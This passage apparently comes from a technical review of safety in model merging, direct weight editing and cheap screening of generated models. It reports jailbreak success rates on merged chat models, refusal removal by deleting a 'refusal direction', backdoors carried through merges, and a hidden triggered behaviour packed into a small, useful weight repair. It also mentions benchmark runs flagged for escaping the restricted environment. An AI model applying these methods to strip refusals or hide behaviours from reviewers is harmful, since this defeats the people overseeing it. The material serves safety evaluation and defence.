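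Hu and colleagues suggest $\lambda = 0.5$ as a sensible default for accuracy and calibration. At that setting, Gemma's ToxiGen score is within 0.1 of the base model's. The score barely changes between 0 and 0.5, which suggests that it was already at the test's floor and that the test couldn't distinguish these models. WMDP scores barely change either, but WMDP measures knowledge, and a model that refuses to explain something dangerous may have the same knowledge as one that explains it.

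Extrapolating past the chat model doesn't make a model safer. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.1 to 2 reduced the score on hard mathematics problems from 55.1% to 0.6%, so a low harm rate at $\lambda = 2$ would be little evidence of safety.

### Adaptive tests

Ma and colleagues ran static tests, which present each request once, and adaptive tests, in which an attacker rewrites the prompt until the model complies or the budget runs out. Both used the same 50 harmful requests, and the adaptive tests used an automated search against each model. The merges shown here used the mathematics adapter with a coefficient of 0.6.

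| Model | Static test | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unmerged | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with mathematics | 10% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmerged | 20% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics | 6% | 12% |
| Mistral-7B, unmerged | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B with mathematics | 64% | 54% |

The Qwen and Llama merges look similar on the static test, but Qwen is weaker under attack. Each figure is rough because the test used only 50 requests. The 28% for the Qwen merge, for instance, has a 95% interval from 17% to 42%. A different attack, which used publicly known prompt wordings, showed a clearer difference, succeeding on 66% to 76% of requests against Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% against Llama's.

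Gemma-2-9B was the most extreme case. After the mathematics merge, it gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests in the static test, the lowest rate of the six chat models in the study, but to 60% under the public wordings. The unmerged Gemma had a rate of 64% under the same attack, so the merge had inherited the weakness. The smaller Qwen model was also weak before merging, with a rate of 76%. Qwen2.5-14B is a possible exception, since its rate rose from 54% to 70% with the mathematics merge, but that difference is eight requests out of 50 and might be partly due to chance.

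Results also depended on which attack the testers picked. Against the merged Gemma, the automated search succeeded on 4% of requests and the public wordings on 60%, so a developer who used only the search would have passed the model. Against Phi-4-mini, the search was more effective, succeeding on 32% of requests compared with 14% for the public wordings. Ma and colleagues classify Phi-4-mini as robust based on the public wordings, which seems generous. It is safer to run several attacks and report the worst result.

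The researchers had also planned in advance to report a general gap between static and adaptive results if it averaged more than 15 points. The gap did not hold across the chat models, so they reported the narrower conclusion that a good static result doesn't predict a good adaptive one. The data support this conclusion well. Llama shows almost no gap, so quoting Gemma's 58-point gap as typical of merged models overstates the finding.

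### Does merging keep safety or erode it?

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models being merged. The control experiment by Zhe and colleagues paired only models that refused harmful requests. The uncensored models in the benchmark no longer did so, and the base models in the calibration study had never properly learned to. When Farn and colleagues merged towards a model with stronger refusals, the refusals came back. Choosing safe components is not always enough, however, because adding a harmless mathematics adapter to Mistral weakened its refusals.

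The rest of the disagreement comes from what people compare the merged model with. Under the adaptive search, the Qwen mathematics merge failed on 28% of requests and unmerged Qwen on 48%, so it is fair to say that merging did not erode safety. It is also fair to call the merged model unsafe, since 28% is far above any limit a developer would be likely to set. A safety case for a merge needs the absolute figure, while the comparison with the components helps developers decide whether to change the merge or choose a different chat model.

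For the same reason, the repair of fine-tuned models remains only partly tested. Farn and colleagues did not try any jailbreak attacks, so their merged models might have recovered little beyond the ability to refuse blunt requests.

### The "safety floor" argument

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the fall in ToxiGen scores but argue that it creates no new risk to the community. They call the base model a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it. They write that a merge of the base and chat models is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", and that an attacker who wants a model without safeguards gains nothing from the merge.

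Their own measurements cast some doubt on the word "inherently". All nine Qwen merges scored below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored above the base on WMDP, by 1.0 to 2.6 points, which means they answered slightly more questions about hazardous topics correctly. These differences are small and could be partly noise. But the argument requires a guarantee, and interpolating between two sets of weights doesn't provide one. The formula doesn't keep a merged model's harm rate between those of its parents, just as it didn't keep Gemma's accuracy on the knowledge test between the parents' scores.

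The comparison also leaves out usefulness. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the merged Gemma model has the same ToxiGen score as the base model, but it solves 43% of a set of hard mathematics problems, against 16% for the base model, and is more than twice as good at following instructions. A model without safeguards is more useful to an attacker if it follows instructions than if it mostly continues text.

Even so, the conclusion about attackers is probably right for these models, because attackers have better options than either the base or the merge. Ma and colleagues tested six public versions of Qwen2.5-7B whose makers had tried to remove the refusals. Five of them gave harmful answers to between 42% and 68% of the 400 requests. Because anyone can download these versions, one more weakened merge makes little difference to someone determined to misuse a model of this size. The argument would not apply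 to a base model that its developer has kept private.

The bigger weakness is that the argument covers only attackers. A school might download a merged Gemma as a homework tutor because it is well calibrated and good at mathematics. The school would expect it to behave like the chat model, which scores 86.4 on ToxiGen, but the merged model scores 43.3. The fact that the base model was also available for download does not help the pupils. For anyone using a merge as an assistant, the relevant comparison is with the assistant they expected. Hu and colleagues seem to accept this in practice, since they warn that any merge needs thorough safety testing before deployment.

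### Safety-aware merging

Safety-aware merging methods try to add a component's skill without the parts of it that weaken refusals. The simplest method, used by Farn and colleagues, keeps only a fraction of the fine-tuning. In their experiments, task scores rose in nine of the twelve combinations, and the largest drop in the other three was 0.003 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. But this method reduces the skill and the damage together, so it is of little use when the skill depends on the full fine-tuning.

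Ma and colleagues propose a more selective repair called SubSafe-Merge. It compares the chat model's weights with those of a public copy that has lost its refusals, and treats the main directions in which they differ as the safety subspace $S$. Before merging, it removes the part of each task vector that lies in those directions:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\, P_{S^\perp}(\tau_i)$$

The symbol $P_{S^\perp}$ stands for this removal. If a task vector were $(3, 4)$ and the safety direction were the first axis, the method would merge $(0, 4)$ instead. The overlap is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the safety subspace, which in this example would be $9/25$, or 36%. The calculation needs no harmful training data.

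The repair was tested on merges in which the uncensored component had a coefficient of 0.6. The last column gives accuracy on school mathematics problems before and after the repair.

| Chat model | Unmerged | Plain merge | Repaired merge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 46.0% | 18.2% | 80% → 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0% | 30.7% | 18.0% | 69% → 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3% | 59.0% | 48.0% | 49% → 49% |

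On the static test, the repair brought all three models back to where they had started, with no measurable loss in mathematics. This result is weaker than it sounds because the uncensored component had hardly any skill to lose. It also had an overlap of 99%, so the method deleted nearly all of it and left something close to the original chat model.

The evidence that real skills would survive is geometric. Task vectors for mathematics, programming, medicine, finance and law each had an overlap of about 0.1%, so the method would barely change them. A harder test would use a component that adds a valuable skill and weakens refusals along the same directions, because the method could then preserve one only by losing some of the other.

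The repair also works only on damage that lies inside the subspace. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with an ordinary instruction-following adapter, the rate of harmful answers rose from 20% to 28%, and it was 29% after the repair. Merging in a model that someone had uncensored by further training raised the rate to 47%, and the repair lowered it only to 45%. Both components overlapped with the subspace by less than 4%. With a component that overlapped by 32%, the repair lowered the rate from 62% to 42%, undoing about half of the increase.

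The repair also does not fix the chat model's original flaws. Under the public prompt wordings, the repaired Qwen merge failed on 76% of the requests, the same as unmerged Qwen. SafeMERGE, an earlier method that discards a component's changes to a whole layer if they overlap too much with the safety subspace, did about equally well in the same comparison, with a static rate of 16.5%, a 74% failure rate under the public wordings and 81% accuracy in mathematics. Both did better than diluting a plain merge by lowering its coefficient to 0.2, which left a static rate of 26.8%.

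### Malicious components

None of the experiments described so far involved deliberate sabotage. A backdoor in one component can carry over into the merged model and affect tasks that honest contributors supplied. Two adapters that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *LoRango* (2026) tested such pairs in image generators, assuming that an attacker had made both adapters and a user loaded them. The attacker's chosen behaviour appeared in 2.8% to 4.6% of images with one adapter and in 97.9% to 98.7% with both.

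An operator with a fixed library of adapters can test every pair. Twenty adapters make 190 pairs, which is manageable, while testing all of the roughly one million possible combinations is not. Testing pairs would miss harm that appears only when three or more adapters are combined. If users can bring adapters from elsewhere, the operator also can't test pairs that include those adapters in advance.

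Defences against backdoors in merges have improved quickly, although the evidence comes from image classifiers. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Backdoor Vectors* that backdoors that can survive merging tend to change the weights in similar ways. A defender can therefore make a simple backdoor, measure how it changes the weights, and subtract that change from the merged model, without knowing anything about the real attack.

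Zhu and colleagues tested the subtraction again in a merge of six classifiers, one of them from an attacker, and compared it with their own method. Their method trains an additional model on 10,000 public images to ignore trigger-like disturbances, then blends it into the merge. The table also includes PAM, an existing defence that makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. The last column is the share of predictions on the other tasks that changed when the trigger was present.

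| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | Changed predictions on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 98.4% | 69.6% |
| Subtraction | 42.9% | 64.2% | 58.5% |
| PAM | 46.7% | 4.4% | 22.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 58.7% | 0.5% | 9.9% |

Subtraction left most of the backdoor in place and reduced accuracy by a third. It did better against an attacker who had trained only an adapter, cutting the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 8.6%, but accuracy again fell by about 20 points. Subtraction may have done poorly partly because Pawlak and colleagues worked mainly on merges of models trained for the same task, while these six had different tasks. The new method's advantage also narrowed against the adapter attack, where it left a success rate of 3.8%, slightly above PAM's 3.1%, with accuracy about two points higher.

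The defence lowered average accuracy by five points, but nearly all of the loss came from two of the six tasks. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on traffic signs, while the other four tasks each lost three points or less.

Zhu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the defence worked and had adapted the backdoor to it. The backdoor's success rate was 2.4% with their method and 80.1% with subtraction. They also measured the backdoor across the whole range of blends between the compromised merge and the additional model, which is closer to testing a family of models than most defence studies get. Their method had the lowest total success rate over the range, but blends that contain little of the additional model still keep some of the backdoor, so the operator has to choose the proportion carefully.

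It is unclear how much of this would work for language models. The classifiers pick from a fixed list of labels, so the defender can train the additional model towards a known right answer for every image. A chat model has many acceptable replies to a harmful request, and a backdoor could make it produce many different bad ones.

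## Experiments in which weights are edited directly

A merge changes nearly every weight in a model, while an edit may change only a tiny fraction of them for a stated purpose, such as correcting a fact or stopping the model from repeating itself. An experiment in November 2026 showed that an edit can be untrustworthy even when it is small and anyone can check whether it achieved its purpose.

### Editing algorithms

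ROME and MEMIT, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022 and 2023, treat a matrix inside a language model as a kind of lookup table. When the model reads "the company's head office", one of its layers produces a list of numbers $k$, the key. The matrix $W$ turns this into a value $Wk$, which helps the model name the city. To store a new city, ROME uses gradients to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model name it. It then changes the matrix so that the key $k_*$ returns that value:

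$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{u^\top}{u^\top k_*}, \qquad u = C^{-1}k_*$$

The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it keeps the average change in their outputs small. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by the same correction times $u^\top k / u^\top k_*$, so the size of the side effect depends on how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. If the key for a sentence about the company's warehouses has a ratio of 0.5, its output changes by half of the correction meant for the head office.

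MEMIT spreads its corrections over several layers to store many facts at once. MEND is a learned editor. Its small trained networks take the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on the correction would use and convert it into a weight change, which makes MEND a hypernetwork.

Newer editing algorithms reduce side effects by allowing changes only in directions that ordinary inputs hardly use. The same restriction helps attackers, because a backdoor has to stay inactive on ordinary inputs. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) cites a backdoor method that uses this restriction. An edit that leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged could therefore still contain a backdoor.

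### The Qwen repair

In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model replaces the formula. In the best-known experiment, Takehi and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight reasoning model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect the weights with Python. It also had practice problems and could make up to 50 requests to run Qwen, each of which could cover hundreds of examples.

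Small reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same few lines. Qwen's documentation warns about this, and the prompt to Astra mentioned it as a possible problem. On MATH-500, a set of 500 difficult mathematics problems, 93.0% of the model's answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the repair from Astra's published logs. Each layer of the model adds its output to a vector of 1,024 numbers called the residual stream. Astra wrote four short passages of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight texts through the model and subtracted the average residual stream of the productive texts from that of the looping ones. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction $u$ in which the residual stream moves when the model loops.

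Astra then looked for weights that push the model in this direction. A layer's output is a weighted sum of the columns $w_j$ of a matrix, so the edit changes columns:

$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u$$

If a column contributes 0.2 along $u$, setting $\alpha = 1$ reduces this to 0. Setting $\alpha = 6$ changes it to −1, so the column now pushes the model away from looping. Astra tried several versions on practice problems, each on a fresh batch:

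| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The random direction is a useful control because it shows that disturbing these layers does not by itself stop the loops. The final edit used the 64 columns in each layer that contributed most to looping. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit covered 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Only 130,188 of the stored values changed, presumably because rounding cancelled the smallest changes.

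Franzen reports the results from the researchers' documentation:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (difficult mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The edit allowed the model to finish its answers, many of which were right, but didn't teach it mathematics. Takehi and colleagues checked this by giving Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops. Gemma's score rose only from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

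None of the four measures covers refusals, even though the edit can push the model along $u$ at every token of every conversation, including conversations that begin with a harmful request.

### Native editing or ordinary steering?

Takehi and colleagues predicted that language models would soon optimise neural network weights "natively", by reasoning about them. Several critics replied that the repair was real but more conventional than this suggests.

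Honnibal (2026) objects in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that the announcement mixes two kinds of experiment. Astra worked from raw numbers alone only on networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a language model, it wrote Python programs, and to repair Qwen it also ran the model. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have tried the same steps.

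Those steps are close to a known technique, activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal state while it runs. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the repair is a special case. If $v_j$ is the multiple of $u$ that the edit adds to column $j$, then the whole change to a layer is

$$\Delta W = u\,v^\top, \qquad \Delta W\,h = (v\cdot h)\,u$$

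where $h$ is the layer's current list of internal values. The edit always pushes along $u$, by an amount that depends on $h$. Wang, Hsu and colleagues credit Astra with one clever choice, which was to derive the direction from short invented texts. This worked substantially better than using Qwen's real answers.

Barry went further and replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which every constraint is linear. According to the logs, Astra found $u$ in 15 minutes and then spent about eight hours choosing the columns and their strengths. Barry instead labelled tokens from Qwen's own answers as looping or productive and solved

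$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |v\cdot h_t| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}$$

The constraints require a strong push away from looping at tokens where the model loops, and almost no push at productive tokens. No choice of $v$ meets every constraint, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the $v_j$ tends to set most of them to zero, so the solution also selects the columns. Each solution took about a minute to compute.

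| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The last row involves no language model at all, since a simple repetition detector supplied the labels for its direction.

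This helps assurance, because a reviewer can rerun a linear program. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026) proposes a similar design, in which a language model may decide what to change but fixed formulas compute the new weights. An optional last step restores the old weights if a separate set of test cases shows no gain or too much damage.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, accepts the repair as solid evidence but notes that little is known about its reliability. Astra made one attempt at each budget, and a larger budget did not always help. With 25 requests to run the model, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was 39.9%, lower than the 49.0% Astra achieved with 10 requests. The experiment also lacks a comparison with simpler ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model samples its words. The sampling settings seem to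 matter, because Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, cite a finding that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings.

Maier also credits the researchers with releasing every prompt, program and result, along with the exact weight changes, which let others test the same edited model. It scored 48.1% on MATH-500 in the original evaluation, 50.9% in Barry's and 51.5% in Mendoza-Smith's. Mendoza-Smith traced part of the difference to the version of the software that runs the model, but couldn't explain the rest. Because identical weights can give results about three points apart, a developer checking whether an edit raised a harm rate by one point should test the original and edited models on the same set-up.

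### Removing refusals without hurting quality

Goedecke compares Astra's procedure with that of Heretic, a public tool for removing refusals. If the looping and productive texts are replaced with requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers, the same procedure gives a direction associated with refusing. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing this direction from the weights can sharply reduce refusals while leaving the model's other abilities mostly intact.

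A common quality check would hardly register such an edit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens, and lower is better:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Suppose the test text has a million tokens, of which 100 are the first word of a refusal. An edit lowers the model's probability for each of these from 0.99 to 0.01 and changes nothing else. Each one adds $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ to the total log loss, but the average over a million tokens rises by only 0.00046. The model has almost stopped refusing, yet a perplexity of 10 would rise only to about 10.005. If the test text were an encyclopedia with no refusals, perplexity might not change at all.

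Perplexity is still worth measuring, since a large rise is a sign that an edit has broken the model. But a small change gives almost no information about how the edit affected refusals, so a developer has to test those directly.

### A second behaviour in the same weights

Mendoza-Smith tested whether someone who receives an edit can conclude that it does little else because it is small and delivers the promised improvement. The test used the Qwen repair, in which Astra raised the model's mathematics score by changing 130,188 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Mendoza-Smith searched for new values for those weights and left all the others unchanged. The new values had to keep the repair and add an unrequested behavior, in which the model opens its output with a fixed, harmless phrase (the marker) when a prompt ends with a particular tag.

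The experiment assumes that the attacker is whoever supplies the edited weights. On the tests that a recipient would naturally run, the two versions look alike:

| Measure | Honest repair | Repair with marker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| GSM8K | 67.6% | 68.6% |
| IFEval | 60.4% | 59.0% |

The unedited model scored 7.7% on MATH-500, so both versions are a huge improvement. The marker itself appeared almost only when it was supposed to. Mendoza-Smith checked this on prompts from IFEval and from IFBench, another instruction-following test:

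| Prompts | With the exact tag | With a similar tag | With no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 268 of 283 (94.7%) | 1 of 283 | 0 of 283 |
| IFBench | 268 of 284 (94.4%) | 17 of 284 | 1 of 284 |

The marker also appeared in none of the 2,000 answers to the MATH-500 problems, so a recipient who checked only the requested benchmark would have seen the full benefit of the repair and no sign of the second behaviour.

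These few weights, 130,188 in total, can do both jobs because the honest repair changes each edited column of 1,024 weights only along the single direction $u$, which leaves the other directions free. Barry's linear program achieved a similar benefit with an eighth as many weights. If the repair has length 1, the reported lengths are 1.11 for the added change and 1.49 for the two together. Two changes at right angles would have a combined length of $\sqrt{1 + 1.11^2} \approx 1.49$, so the second behaviour uses the same weights but hardly interferes with the repair.

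One counterexample refutes the trust argument, which was supposed to work for any edit that is sparse and passes the benchmark. Such an edit can still have other effects, because sparsity limits only where it acts, and passing the benchmark shows only that it does what the recipient asked for.

Mendoza-Smith found the values with gradient-based optimisation, not by asking a language model to write them. The result therefore shows that suitable values exist, but not whether, or how often, Astra or any other editor would insert a second behaviour on its own. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) found that language models can write backdoors into small classifiers on request. Astra's backdoors had an attack success rate of 100% on all three kinds of target model. Neither study tested whether a language model could hide a backdoor inside a useful repair.

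The experiment also covers one model, one repair and one marker. Starting a reply with a fixed phrase is simpler than giving subtly bad medical advice, for example, and the more complex behavior might not fit in the same weights. Three repeat runs produced the marker on 56 or 57 of 64 tagged prompts, just short of the original run's 58, which was also the threshold Mendoza-Smith had set in advance. They still show that the original result was not a fluke. Each run cost less than $10, including the tests. The effect on instruction following is less certain, because the data are compatible with a loss of up to 7.6 points on IFEval.

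A recipient could require an edit not only to be sparse but also to have the form $uv^\top$ in each layer. The honest repair has this form, so 1,024 numbers for $u$ and 64 for $v$ describe it almost completely in each layer. The 64 columns contain 65,536 numbers, so the requirement would leave the supplier about a sixtieth as many to choose. Mendoza-Smith restricted only which weights could change and the overall size of the change, so the version with the marker probably doesn't have this form, and a simple calculation might expose it. The requirement alone would not make an edit safe, because $v\cdot h$ depends on the input, and an attacker might be able to fit a trigger into that dependence.

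Recomputing the edit is a better check when the supplier has kept good records. Astra's logs contain the eight texts, the two layers and the value of $\alpha$, so anyone can use them to recompute the repair and compare the weights. The version with the marker would fail this comparison. If the weights match, the recipient only has to review a short procedure instead of 130,188 unexplained numbers.

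### Writing a network from nothing

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to write complete networks that play simplified Atari games, without tools or any way to test the networks. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, Astra's network scored 517. A network the researchers trained for 500 million steps scored 25, although their training was probably not well tuned. Trained networks did better in the other two games, narrowly in Asterix and clearly in Seaquest.

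Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the Breakout experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. The method works, but the same request produced one network much worse than the others, so each written network needs its own test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could also write working networks, but in five of nine runs it used up its output allowance before writing any weights.

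To rule out memorisation, the researchers invented two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down. The networks Astra wrote for these versions scored an average of 515, while its network for ordinary Breakout scored almost zero on them.

The networks were unusually easy to understand. Astra had given only 815 of the 20,486 weights nonzero values, and many were so large that the units behaved like switches. Goworek and colleagues gave the network to two language models, which independently translated it back into ordinary Python code. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The programs showed, for instance, that the network predicts where the ball will land and does not use information about the bricks.

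Readable code is a far better basis for a safety argument than a list of weights. A reviewer could check a small steering controller by reading its code, provided that someone confirms that the code and the network behave the same way. This advantage is limited to tasks that a short program can do, and those tasks may not need a network. Maier notes the lack of a comparison with the same strategy written as ordinary code, and in the Turing Institute's tests every model's programs scored higher than its networks.

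The approach works much less well for tasks without an obvious program. When the researchers asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without data, its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and ordinary training gives 96.7%. The researchers also found that language models are much worse at auditing trained language models from their weights than at decoding networks written this way.

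### Edits that remove obstacles and edits that add abilities

Takehi and colleagues concluded from the failure with Gemma that an edit can remove an obstacle but cannot add an ability the model lacks. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) tested this on tasks that had no single fault to fix. They had Claude Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which can also read images, for six tasks, including transcribing handwriting and extracting tables. Claude could practise on one set of examples, but the final test used a private set on another machine.

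Most of the successful edits changed how the model writes its answers without improving its ability to read. The best one cut the character error rate on pages of printed English from 0.67 to 0.36, largely by stopping the model from answering in the wrong format. On English handwriting, the editor noticed that the reference answers put a space before punctuation marks. An edit that made the model follow this convention cut the word error rate by about 40%, but the character error rate barely changed and the model was no better at reading.

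The model lacked the ability to read Arabic handwriting. The editor calculated that even perfectly boosting the model's first choice would raise the probability of the right token only from 0.269 to 0.30. A small edit made the output more consistent, but no edit taught the model to read the script.

The mathematics task is the most instructive for safety. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and about two thirds of the unedited model's replies hit that limit, so the practice score depended mainly on finishing within it. The editor made the model more concise, which in the longer of the two runs raised the score on practice problems held back for checking by 4.3 points. On the private test, which had harder questions, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.1% (from 61 to 42 correct answers out of 246). The shorter run ended at 19.9% on the same test. These drops did not involve sabotage. The editor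 raised the score available to it, and in the process the model lost reasoning it needed for the harder questions.

A safety request could easily go wrong in the same way. An editor whose practice score counts refusals of blunt harmful requests may produce a model that refuses those but few other harmful requests. Hennara and colleagues also found that suppressing an unwanted token often just promoted the next wrong one. Similarly, an edit that stops a model from opening with "Sure, here is how" might lead it to open a harmful answer with different words. Developers therefore need safety tests that the editor has never been given and cannot run.

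An editor that recognised impossible requests would avoid some of this. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested for this ability by mixing requests for knowledge a model had never had with requests that were difficult but possible. The rest of its 42 tasks covered reading weights, repairing networks, writing them from scratch and compressing them without data, and a perfect score is 1.

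| Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (10) | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Repairing (13) | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Spotting impossible edits (5) | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Writing (6) | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
| Compressing (8) | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

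GPT-6.1 Sol did only nine of the repair tasks. On the 38 tasks that all five models attempted, it averaged 0.568 over the five kinds of task, and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.546. GPT-6 Astra was not tested.

The three Claude models distinguished impossible edits from hard ones no better than chance, and the other two models scored lower. The larger Claude models were much better than the smaller ones at writing networks, but no better at making this distinction. A more capable editor may therefore be more likely to carry out a possible request without being more likely to decline an impossible one.

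These scores are lower bounds because 39 of the 312 runs count as zero until someone reviews them. An automatic audit flagged those runs for possible rule-breaking, such as attempts to use gradient descent or escape the restricted environment. Some may be false alarms, but a safety argument that relies on the editor using an approved method needs this sort of monitoring.

The scoring formula also reflects what people currently worry about in an edit:

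$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-2.23\,D}\,(1 - 0.1\,u_{\text{edit}})\Big(1 - 0.1\,\frac{E}{E_{\text{budget}}}\Big)$$

Here $S^+$ is the improvement on the requested task, $D$ is the damage to other abilities, $u_{\text{edit}}$ is the size of the edit relative to its limit, and $E$ is the computation used. A 10% drop in other abilities lowers the score by a fifth. The paper's example of a test for such damage is MMLU, a set of exam questions on many subjects. If all the damage tests are of this kind, removing every refusal would not lower an edit's score.

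Fixed formulas still do better than language models on some of these tasks. Yao's method scored 0.373 on WeightBench's four tasks about reasoning loops, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.284. But Yao sees a role for language models in tasks that require open-ended planning, such as designing a controller.

### Models that rewrite themselves

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, graded answers and a way to run itself. The model diagnosed a weakness and made an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 new problems, or about 32 more correct answers. It submitted an edit only when its own tests supported it, and accuracy did not fall in any of the first eight sessions in which it submitted one. The ability depended on size, and a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family made no edit.

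Each new edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. This helps with assurance because a reviewer has only one change to compare with the original model and can undo it in one step. But each new edit also invalidates any safety test of the previous version. If the model edits itself every day, a full safety test has to take less than a day, or the tested version will never be the one in use.

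A model that accepts edits when its own mathematics tests improve could accept one that also makes it refuse requests less often, because those tests don't measure refusals. Someone else would have to run the safety tests and have the power to reject the edit.

Fan and colleagues also gave the model a damaged copy of itself. The model located the corrupted matrix and wrote new values for it without seeing the original weights. Although it used only text problems in mathematics, the repair raised the copy's accuracy on six image tests from 7% to 70%, which is 83% of the undamaged model's accuracy. The wider effect was welcome here, but it shows that an edit can affect tasks very different from the problems used to find it. A model that can repair such damage might also be able to restore dangerous knowledge that developers removed by deliberately damaging a model's weights. The experiment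 didn't test this, and rebuilding one corrupted matrix may be much easier than recovering knowledge that someone has tried to erase.

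## Trials of methods that inspect or test each output

Testing a generated model can take far more compute than generating it, so several research groups have looked for checks that need little enough compute to run on every new model before anyone uses it. Some checks compute statistics of the weights without running the model. Others run the model on a small set of prompts chosen to provoke hidden behaviour, or give the weights to a language model to audit. Many of the published scores are perfect or close to it, but they come from trials in which bad models were common. In practice bad models may be rare, in which case a check with even a small false-positive rate could flag more good models than bad ones.

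### Why rare faults are hard to screen for

Suppose an operator screens a million adapters, of which 0.1% are bad. The detector catches 95% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Good | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,900 | 949,100 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1.9% of the flagged adapters are bad, or about one in 54. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the adapters is bad, $s$ is the detector's sensitivity and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

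$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{flagged}) = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

In a trial where half the adapters are bad, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct. That figure is relevant to an investigator who already has good reason to suspect a particular adapter, but it is of little use for judging how well the detector would screen uploads.

Screening still helps. Among the adapters that pass, about one in 19,000 is bad instead of one in 1,000, and the operator needs to run the expensive test on only 5% of the total. But this assumes that the expensive test can find the fault. If the fault is a backdoor with an unknown trigger, the test may find nothing wrong with any of the 50,900 flagged adapters, and the operator must then either release them all or turn away about one customer in twenty.

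For at least half of the alarms to be genuine, the detector could flag at most 950 of the 999,000 good adapters, a false-alarm rate of 0.095%. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a detector has a rate this low would require testing it on about 3,150 good adapters without a single false alarm.

### The spectral signature of an adapter

The most common weight statistics come from singular values. Any matrix, including an adapter's change $\Delta W = BA$, can be written as a sum of simple pieces:

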